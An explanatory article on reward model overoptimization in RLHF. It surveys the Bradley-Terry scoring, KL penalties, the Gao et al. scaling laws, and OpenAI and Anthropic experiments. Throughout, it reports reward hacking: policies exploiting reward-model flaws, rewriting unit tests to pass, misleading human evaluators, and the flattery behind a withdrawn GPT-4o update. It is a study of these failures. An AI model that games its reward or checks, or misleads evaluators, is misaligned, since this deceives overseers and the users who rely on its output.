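# Evidence of Reward Model Overoptimization in Production Language Model Training

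## What reward model overoptimization is, and what counts as evidence of it

A reward model scores a language model's responses by imitating human judgements of quality. Reward model overoptimization occurs when a developer keeps training the language model to raise that score past the point where a higher score still means a better response. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Because the reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, training hard against it can favour responses that score well for the wrong reasons, such as length or a confident tone.

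Reward model overoptimization can occur during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one stage of a longer process in which developers also train models on example answers and on rewards that a program can check.

### From comparisons to a score

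A reward model starts from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole until preferred responses tend to get the higher number. Anthropic's papers call the result a preference model. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard tool for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

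P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among raters. It predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring response when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each rater's choice. A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

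The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. If the reward rises from 2 to 5 during training, the formula predicts that about 95% of raters would choose a late response scoring 5 over an early one scoring 2. Testing that prediction requires asking human raters to compare the responses.

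### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This score is the proxy reward. It stands in for a judgement called the gold standard, which in practice means fresh human ratings or the best available substitute. Developers need the proxy because, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the policy produces too many responses for people to rate affordably in real time.

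Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, then averages over the responses that the trained policy produces. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers a 50% chance each, and training shifts them to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

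Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, used this form of the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

In it, x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the policy in training, π_SFT is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The team used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026.

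It is less clear how much the penalty protects against overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that at any given distance from the starting policy, quality was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but it leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this formula is an upper bound. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a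 comparable effect, so KL figures are not comparable across the two methods.

### When a higher score stops helping

Wahi's test for overoptimization, which applies to any training run, is whether the proxy reward rises between two points in training while an independent measure of task performance falls. This usually follows a useful phase in which both rise.

Optimizing against a flawed reward model does not necessarily reduce quality. If the model scored every response exactly three points too high, the ranking of responses would be unchanged, and selecting on the score would do no harm. Random error does limited harm. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. Part of every gain in the score then comes from noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, half the gain is real.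 Quality still rises in this case, but by less than the score does.

An actual fall requires a further cause, which Gao and colleagues identify mainly as responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better among those that raters compared, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

The decline is not mathematically inevitable, as the example of the constant error shows. According to Wahi, quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and later recover, depending on how the reward model's errors line up with the behaviour that optimization favours. Some accounts nevertheless treat the decline as inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Fudan NLP Group, calls it a structural guarantee, and Lambert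 calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF. Whether a particular developer's run reached a decline is an empirical question.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In Lambert's account, an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning reward, but the reward does not quite measure the right thing. Testing the policy on unseen prompts with the same reward model is the natural check for overfitting, but it could therefore miss overoptimization. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, write that a policy "overfits" its reward model.

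Reward hacking is the broader term, covering any case in which a policy earns high reward through a flaw in the reward. For mathematics and coding, developers often use a rule-based or verifiable reward instead of a learned model of preferences. A program compares the answer with a key or runs unit tests on the code. A policy can exploit this kind of reward too, for instance by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Wang and colleagues class such cases as exploitation of the environment, separate from exploitation of a reward model's blind spots. These cases show a flaw in a particular checker but do not show how well a reward model imitates raters.

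### Two gaps between the score and the goal

The model–rater gap is the difference between what a reward model scores highly and what raters would choose. Stiennon and colleagues measured an instance of it by having people improve summaries through small edits, then comparing how often human judges and a reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against that reward model could gain reward from padding that raters would not prefer.

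The rater–developer gap arises when raters approve of something the developer does not want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project on training from human feedback in which labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' judgments would not close this gap, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

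In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness, human ratings and the training reward separately. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. One of their reward models came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained against this reward model, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A developer who looked only at human ratings would have concluded that the model had improved. The model was small and the time limit tight, so the experiment shows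 that human approval can rise without a matching rise in accuracy, but not how large this effect is in commercial training.

The two gaps need different remedies. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparison data brought the proxy closer to its gold standard, which helps with the model–rater gap. But when raters approve of the wrong thing, imitating them more closely may only make training more effective at producing it.

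### What a developer can offer as evidence

Evidence of overoptimization comes in several grades, according to how directly it compares the proxy reward with the gold standard.

The best evidence a developer can offer is fresh human ratings from several stages of training. The developer saves the policy at intervals, asks people to compare its outputs with a fixed reference, and checks the results against the reward curve. This can show a decline, when it began and how large it was. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar comparison using summarizers trained with different KL penalties, rather than checkpoints of one policy, and found that ratings fell under heavy optimization. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives much weaker evidence, because a policy can pass its peak and still end up better than it began. Even a full set of ratings can't reveal the rater–developer gap, as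 Wen and colleagues' study of human evaluators showed.

A held-out reward model is a cheap substitute for human raters. The developer trains a second reward model on separate data and uses it to score the policy at every checkpoint, without training the policy on those scores. If the two models' scores diverge, the policy has probably exploited something peculiar to the reward model it trained against, though the divergence alone does not prove that people would like the responses less. Agreement between the scores is even weaker evidence that the policy has not overoptimized. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that training against one reward model could fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data. It also found errors shared by every reward model in a group, which a held-out model would miss. Groups whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better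 than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, so a held-out model built on the same pretrained base is presumably a poorer check.

The next kind of evidence is a score on an outside benchmark that falls while reward rises. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) contains a clear research example. A group of language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and training raised their combined score. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of such problems with known answers, improved at first and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Checking against known answers avoids the raters' errors. But a benchmark covers one skill, and training on one kind of task can weaken another for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The evidence is strong when the benchmark tests what the reward was supposed to measure, as it did here, and much weaker otherwise.

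A developer may also give a reason for a design choice, for example that the team kept a training stage short to avoid reward hacking. This shows that the team considered the risk serious enough to act on. Developers usually don't report how large the problem was, however, and it can be unclear whether they saw a decline in their own runs or relied on other people's papers. A safeguard with no stated reason is weaker evidence still. A KL penalty, for example, also helps keep outputs varied, so its use does not imply that anyone observed overoptimization.

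The last kind of evidence is the post-mortem of a released model, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users. A post-mortem is excellent evidence that something went wrong in a real product, but it is often poor evidence of the cause, because the developer reconstructs the cause afterwards from a training process with many parts and decides how much to publish. A related case from Lambert shows why such explanations need caution. When chat models refused harmless requests in 2023, many people blamed "too much RLHF", but data guidelines and the instructions that developers gave the deployed models also shaped the behaviour.

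### Why so little of it is public

Human ratings are expensive. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons and reported that their training set took thousands of labeler hours and much of the researchers' own time. Tracing a decline costs even more because it requires many measurements of small differences. Gao and colleagues say this expense is why researchers had often seen overoptimization but seldom measured it carefully.

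There is also a selection effect, because a developer who tracks quality during training has good reason to release a checkpoint from before the decline, and the public never sees the worse, later ones. The over-trained summarizers of 2020 are documented because the team made them deliberately, to find out how far it could push an earlier version of its reward model. Lambert adds that large companies often keep their leading methods private. A developer that reports no overoptimization may therefore have had a run that never declined or one that it stopped in time.

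Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human raters by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a synthetic gold standard. As they optimized against a proxy reward model, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The β term produces the decline, and β was smaller for larger proxy reward models.

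"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shows that the gold-standard score can decline as a policy is optimized, and how that decline varies with the size of the reward model. It doesn't show whether this happens in production, partly for reasons listed in the paper. A synthetic gold standard leaves out the gap between what raters prefer and what developers want, and the errors of two related reward models may overlap in ways that the errors of a reward model and a person do not. The policies had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the reward model stayed fixed, and nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. A developer preparing a product can collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and stop early. Only developers' own measurements can settle whether such a decline occurred while they were training the models that people use.

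## 2019–2021: Human ratings of models trained too far against a reward model

OpenAI made the earliest measurements of overoptimization in language models that used human judgment as the gold standard. Its researchers trained summarizers in 2019 and 2020 and a question-answering system in 2021, and paid people to compare the outputs. The researchers did not trust the ratings from the 2019 project, and its failure influenced how they collected data for the 2020 project, which produced a curve of reward against human preference.

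### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 human choices were enough for these tasks, and labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles, used up to 60,000 labels each.

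Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These results looked too good, and the team called them worrisome. The model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it copied somewhat selectively and usually skipped opening greetings. Labelers preferred an even cruder summary, the source's first three sentences, to the trained model's on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

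Labelers favored copied text partly because their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true to their source. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But accuracy does not explain why labelers ranked copied text above human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labelers were saving time, since they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source.

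The team's method of collecting labels made this harder to catch. Labelers rated new outputs while the policy was training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times. For summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. But a bug in any part of the system could stop the whole run, and quality control lagged behind training. By the time Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, identified a careless worker, that worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the labelers less than half the time (46% in the paper's main text, 38% in an appendix), while random choice would give 25%.

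This is a case of the rater–developer gap. Fresh labels did not help because they reflected the same preference for copying. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluation by the same pool of labelers shows only that a model has learned to please them, and they published samples so readers could judge for themselves.

The same paper describes an experiment without a KL penalty. The reward came from a classifier that the team had trained on Amazon product reviews to judge whether text was positive. The policy learned to answer unrelated passages with the same string of words, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. The problem was obvious without human labelers. However, the experiment used a stand-in for human judgement and deliberately removed a safeguard, so it does not show how far a policy can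 be optimized against a reward model built from human comparisons before people start to dislike the results.

### The 2020 summarization pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues set out to answer that question, but first they improved the ratings. They replaced continuous labeling with large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a sample of paired summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four options, but they suggest that the labelers' preferences now roughly matched the researchers'. That makes their ratings a much better gold standard for this task.

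The team first fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. To limit the effect of length, it used only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Labelers compared summaries from the current policy (the model being trained), earlier models and the original Reddit users. After each batch, the team retrained the reward model on all comparisons to date. It trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

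Moderate training against the reward model worked. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of comparisons after the team corrected for summary length.

### Where human preference and the score parted

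The team trained a series of policies with different KL penalties to find the limits of a reward model. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point and earn a higher reward. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Human-written summaries had an average reward of zero, so the team could use a policy's reward to predict how often it would win these comparisons, then check the prediction against the actual win rate.

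Light optimization improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, the actual win rate fell behind the prediction and then declined. Eventually, the paper reports, the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", so that a higher score meant a worse summary. The turn appears on a graph, and the text puts no KL value on it. An appendix does list the distances that several policies reached:

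| Policy | Reward model | Penalty strength (β) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | Earlier version | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Earlier version | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Earlier version | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Over-trained example | Earlier version | Not stated | 250 |
| Final, 1.3 billion parameters | Final version | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Final, 6.7 billion parameters | Final version | 0.05 | 14.0 |

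Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 let the policy move five times as far from the starting policy. The over-trained example moved about 14 times as far as the final small policy, or nearly four times as far on the square-root scale that Gao and colleagues later used. Its divergence of 250, spread over a 48-token summary, means that the over-trained policy gave a typical token of its own output about 180 times the probability that the starting policy gave it. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5 for the final small policy.

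One post complained that a landlord had not repaired a broken fridge. The over-trained policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" In most of the published examples, somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise, this has a "negatively effecting" influence on some part of life, and the summary ends with swearing and a misspelled plea for help. The policy had kept only the features of a summary that the reward model could recognize. Unlike the repeated gibberish of 2019, these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, according to the team, which also described them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies.

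The closing pleas may have come from a flaw that the team measured separately in its final reward models. It took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. This made the summaries worse, because people don't use that forum to seek advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model still gave the altered summary a higher score about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 26% of the time. Around two-thirds of the posts in the training dataset were about relationships, and many such posts do ask for advice, so a small reward model could easily have learned to associate a request for help with a good summary. But the team did not test whether this caused the pleas, and the over-trained policy was trained against an earlier reward model than the ones in this test.

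A larger reward model did worse than a smaller one on a test that compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The larger model correctly gave the single title a higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. A policy trained against the larger model could therefore have exploited different flaws.

### Why that reward model failed, and what the team changed

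The appendix also lists the sources of each reward model's training data, which help explain the decline. The earlier reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL divergence of just 1.8 from its starting point. The rest used human-written summaries, summaries from models that imitated them, and best-of-n samples with n no higher than 63. The training data therefore included almost no text of the kind that heavy optimization produces, so the reward model was extrapolating when it scored policies at a divergence of 250.

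The final reward model had better coverage because its training data added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies that had reached 9.4 and 19.0, roughly as far as the final policies would go. The final policies were therefore less likely to be exploiting the same flaws, but the published curve covers only the earlier reward model, so it does not show where the final one would have failed. The final policies' wins over human-written summaries do not rule out overoptimization, since a policy trained past its peak can still beat a fairly weak reference.

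Even within the normal range, outputs became harder to judge after training. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the larger model before reinforcement learning, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the larger policy after training. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a wide margin of error, so the drop can't all be attributed to the reward model. Two good summaries of the same post are hard to rank. This makes overoptimization difficult to detect early, because the differences are smallest, and the ratings noisiest, near the peak.

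Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the model trained only to imitate human summaries. As the number of samples grew, human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than for those selected by the reward models, then fell faster. Overoptimization therefore occurred with a hand-written measure as well as with learned reward models, which were considerably harder to exploit.

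When best-of-n and reinforcement learning policies had the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the starting point in KL divergence. The paper mentions this without showing the data. If this holds generally, reward is a better indicator of a policy's quality than distance from the starting point. By the standard formula, even best-of-n with 2,048 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 6.6, so these experiments could not come close to the KL divergence that the over-trained policy reached.

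The curve is direct evidence that a policy optimized against human comparisons can become worse by human judgement, because people judged the outputs and the results contradicted the reward model's predictions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the team over-trained on purpose and used small policies on a single task with short outputs. The results don't show how often a developer would reach that point by accident.

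### WebGPT and the limits of one reward model

A year later, OpenAI researchers encountered the problem in a larger system they were trying to make as good as possible. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers and tried two ways of optimizing against it.

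Best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little improvement over best-of-n alone. For its main evaluation, the team chose only models that used best-of-n without reinforcement learning.

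Nakano and colleagues suggested that the combination might have failed because both methods optimize against the same reward model, "which can easily be overoptimized", especially by reinforcement learning. Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation models and best-of-n, so it included few answers like those that reinforcement learning produces. The training data for the earlier summarization reward model had the same weakness.

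The team listed several other explanations that fit the results equally well. Drawing 64 answers uses much more computation at inference, and it lets the system visit many more websites and choose among them afterwards. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n fewer alternatives to choose from. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and the team found that tuning the imitation model properly had already closed much of the gap that reinforcement learning had seemed to open. No experiment in the paper separates these causes. Reinforcement learning also improved the answers overall, as the 58% figure shows, so WebGPT is not an example of human ratings falling below where they started.

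The team added a KL penalty to reduce overoptimization and also stopped each run early, at a KL divergence of about 12 per question for the largest model, 6.8 for the middle one and 10.5 for the smallest. For the largest model, people compared answers from "a couple of different KL budgets" before the team chose one. The team used those results to help choose limits for the smaller models, because human evaluation was noisy and expensive. Each comparison took a labeler around ten minutes, so the project's 21,500 comparisons represent about 3,600 hours of work.

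To save on human ratings, the team used a held-out reward model for many of its other experiments. This model predicted human preference well for best-of-n, but the researchers limited that claim to cases where they had not used reinforcement learning against a reward model. This restriction matters because reinforcement learning is where developers would most want a warning that doesn't require human ratings.

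With WebGPT, what raters rewarded could again differ from what the developers wanted. Labelers judged whether the references the model had collected supported its claims, which was faster and more consistent than having them research the questions themselves. The team recognized that this rewards a model for choosing sources that labelers find convincing, even if they give a one-sided picture. It saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and expected the problem to grow with more capable models.

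### From research models to InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow a wide range of written instructions. The training prompts included requests that customers had submitted to earlier InstructGPT models through OpenAI's website for trying out its models. Labelers compared outputs, and their preferences supplied the reward, as in the summarization work.

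InstructGPT makes the earlier experiments relevant to production, but their numbers do not apply to it. The summarization researchers could spend months agreeing with labelers on what a good summary was, whereas InstructGPT had to handle many kinds of request. Its reported improvements, such as more appropriate outputs, were also based on labelers' judgement. KL divergence accumulates with every token, so an amount that was safe for a 48-token summary of a Reddit post gives little guidance on how far to train a model that writes answers of any length.

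## 2022: Anthropic's reward curves and the point where two reward models disagree

OpenAI's early measurements came from systems that each did one job, such as summarizing posts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied a general-purpose assistant at Anthropic. They found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL divergence. They also found that, after a certain point in training, two reward models trained on separate halves of the same data gave different estimates of how much the policy had improved.

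The data came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team used these to train reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and then trained policies of the same sizes with PPO. The policies started from models that the team had trained to behave as if every conversation opened with examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue, whereas OpenAI's had first learned to imitate human-written demonstrations.

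Anthropic supervised its crowdworkers lightly, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. Their choices are therefore a rough guide to what Anthropic wanted. They are still the right standard for measuring the gap between the reward models and the crowdworkers, since the models were trained to predict these same people's choices.

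### Calibration at ordinary and high scores

A reward model is well calibrated if raters prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Bai and colleagues tested this by grouping held-out comparisons by the gap between the two scores and checking how often raters preferred the higher-scoring response in each group. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, because raters preferred the higher-scoring response more often than the formula predicted.

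These results apply to responses like the ones in the training data. Accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses scored above a high threshold, and it kept falling as the team raised that threshold. As with OpenAI's summaries, good responses were harder to rank, partly because their scores were close together, and the training data also contained fewer of them. The team's final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons between responses from the starting model, 70% between responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% between responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

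Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, which the reward model scores least reliably. A reward curve may therefore not predict human preference late in training, even if the reward model is well calibrated on ordinary conversations.

### Why reward rises with the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues plotted each policy's reward against the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The points lay close to a straight line early in every run and for much of training overall. Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model produced roughly parallel lines.

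A straight line on this graph means that doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL divergence. For example, a policy that gained 1 point at a divergence of 9 would gain 2 points at 36 and 3 at 81.

The team explained the pattern with a short argument about small changes. Suppose the starting policy gives response y the probability π(y), and training changes that probability by δ(y). Probabilities must add up to one, so the changes add up to zero. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is

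KL = Σ (π(y) + δ(y)) × log(1 + δ(y)/π(y))

For a small number u, log(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. Substituting this and multiplying out gives a term equal to the sum of the changes, which is zero, plus terms in the square of the changes. Ignoring anything smaller leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ δ(y)²/π(y)

The average reward changes by Σ δ(y) r(y), where δ(y) is the change in the probability of response y and r(y) is its score. If every change doubles, the gain in reward doubles, but the KL divergence quadruples because it depends on the squares of the changes. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as long as training keeps moving the policy in the same direction. The argument would fail if the starting policy were already at a peak of the reward, where small changes gain nothing. The team saw no reason to expect that, because nobody had yet optimized the policy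 for this reward.

A policy with only two possible responses illustrates the approximation. The better response scores 1 point more than the other, and the policy initially chooses each half the time.

| Probability of the better response | Gain in reward | Exact KL divergence | Small-change formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
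| 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Moving from 60% to 70% doubles the gain and multiplies the KL divergence by about 4.1. At 90%, the gain is four times what it was at 60%, but the divergence is 18 times as large. The formula predicts 16 times, so it has started to become less accurate.

Real training may not stay within the range of small changes. For instance, a KL divergence of 25 over a 32-token response means that the policy gives a typical token of its output about 2.2 times its original probability. Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight line that the changes were small, and did not check this independently.

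*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) later derived the square-root relationship without assuming small changes. It showed that average reward can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL), where σ reflects how widely the starting policy's rewards vary, provided that extreme rewards are no more common than in a normal distribution. With σ equal to 1, the largest possible gain is 4 points at a divergence of 8 and 8 points at a divergence of 32. If the rewards follow a normal distribution exactly, the best possible policy reaches this limit at every divergence, so a plot of reward against √KL can stay straight far from the starting point. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a limit of the same form for best-of-n sampling.

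The Anthropic team had guessed that its line might be an upper bound on reward, and Mroueh's proof supports a version of that guess. But the bound depends on the starting policy's rewards, and the proof doesn't show that a particular training run will reach it.

Bai and colleagues conjectured some uses for the relation. If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a developer could train a small policy and use its slope to forecast the reward of a large one. They also suggested that while reward stays on the line, training may only be increasing the frequency of good responses the model could already produce, and that a departure from the line might mean the model had learned something new. In support, they noted that OpenAI's summarization results showed a similar pattern when researchers selected the highest-scoring samples from an unchanged model.

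### What the line leaves out

The vertical axis of this graph shows the reward model's own score, not human preference, and that score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. In Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the proxy reward kept growing roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence after the gold score had peaked. Mroueh showed that when a proxy overestimates the quality of an optimized policy's responses, the limit on the true gain is lower. A developer who watched only the reward and the KL divergence would see nothing unusual when quality began to decline.

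The KL penalty also did little to restrain these policies. The team subtracted 0.001 times the KL divergence from the reward, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 points changes the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. OpenAI used a coefficient 50 times as large for its final summarizers, which lowered the smaller one's reward by about 0.9 points at a divergence of 18.

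The penalty would also have stopped training only at a very large KL divergence. For illustration, if reward rose by 0.3 points for each unit of the square root of the KL divergence and never slowed, the penalty would outweigh further gains only once the divergence passed 22,500. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary."

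PPO also restrained the policy by limiting how far each update could move it from its recent version. Gao and colleagues noted that this limit indirectly makes the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly. In their runs, the limit seemed to result in less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### The split experiment

To save on human ratings, Bai and colleagues checked the policy's reward with a held-out reward model. They split the main dataset into halves of roughly 70,000 comparisons each and trained a reward model on each half. They used one (the training model) to train the policy and the other (the test model) only to score it. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of held-out examples to make the scores comparable.

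The team ran two versions of the experiment. In one, it trained policies of all seven sizes against a reward model with 52 billion parameters, and in the other, it trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. In each version, test models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training, giving 49 combinations of policy and test model.

In every case the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the training model's score was higher. In the run that the paper highlights, they agreed for about 150,000 training samples. By then the policy had probably started to exploit quirks that the training model had learned from its half of the data.

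Bai and colleagues describe such a policy as over-optimized, but a test score can lag behind the training score while still rising, so the responses were not necessarily getting worse. The figure of 150,000 is also specific to this setup, in which responses were limited to 32 tokens and PPO made two passes over each sample.

Larger reward models did better by two measures. After 200,000 training samples, the gap in scores between small and large policies was bigger when larger test models scored them. This suggests that larger models were better at telling policies apart, although it doesn't show what would happen to a policy trained against them. More directly, policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while policies of the same sizes trained against a large reward model had this problem to a lesser degree. This comparison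 may somewhat overstate the large reward model's advantage, because a scoring model of the same size probably shares some of its errors.

Some of the trouble with small models may instead have arisen because nearly all the comparisons involved responses from models with 52 billion parameters, so a small policy's responses were unfamiliar to every reward model. Training was also less stable at small sizes, and the team cut some runs short.

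### Errors that both halves share

The researchers warned that the split experiments "are not conclusive since the train and test PMs may exhibit correlated robustness failures" (PMs are preference models). The same crowdworkers produced both halves of the data, mostly by talking to the same models, and both reward models had the same kind of pretraining. A mistake from any of these shared sources is likely to appear in both reward models.

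Crowdworkers rarely checked facts, for example, and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The reward model trained on each half of the data would therefore score responses with such links higher. A policy that invented more of them could raise both scores, and the test would not reveal the problem.

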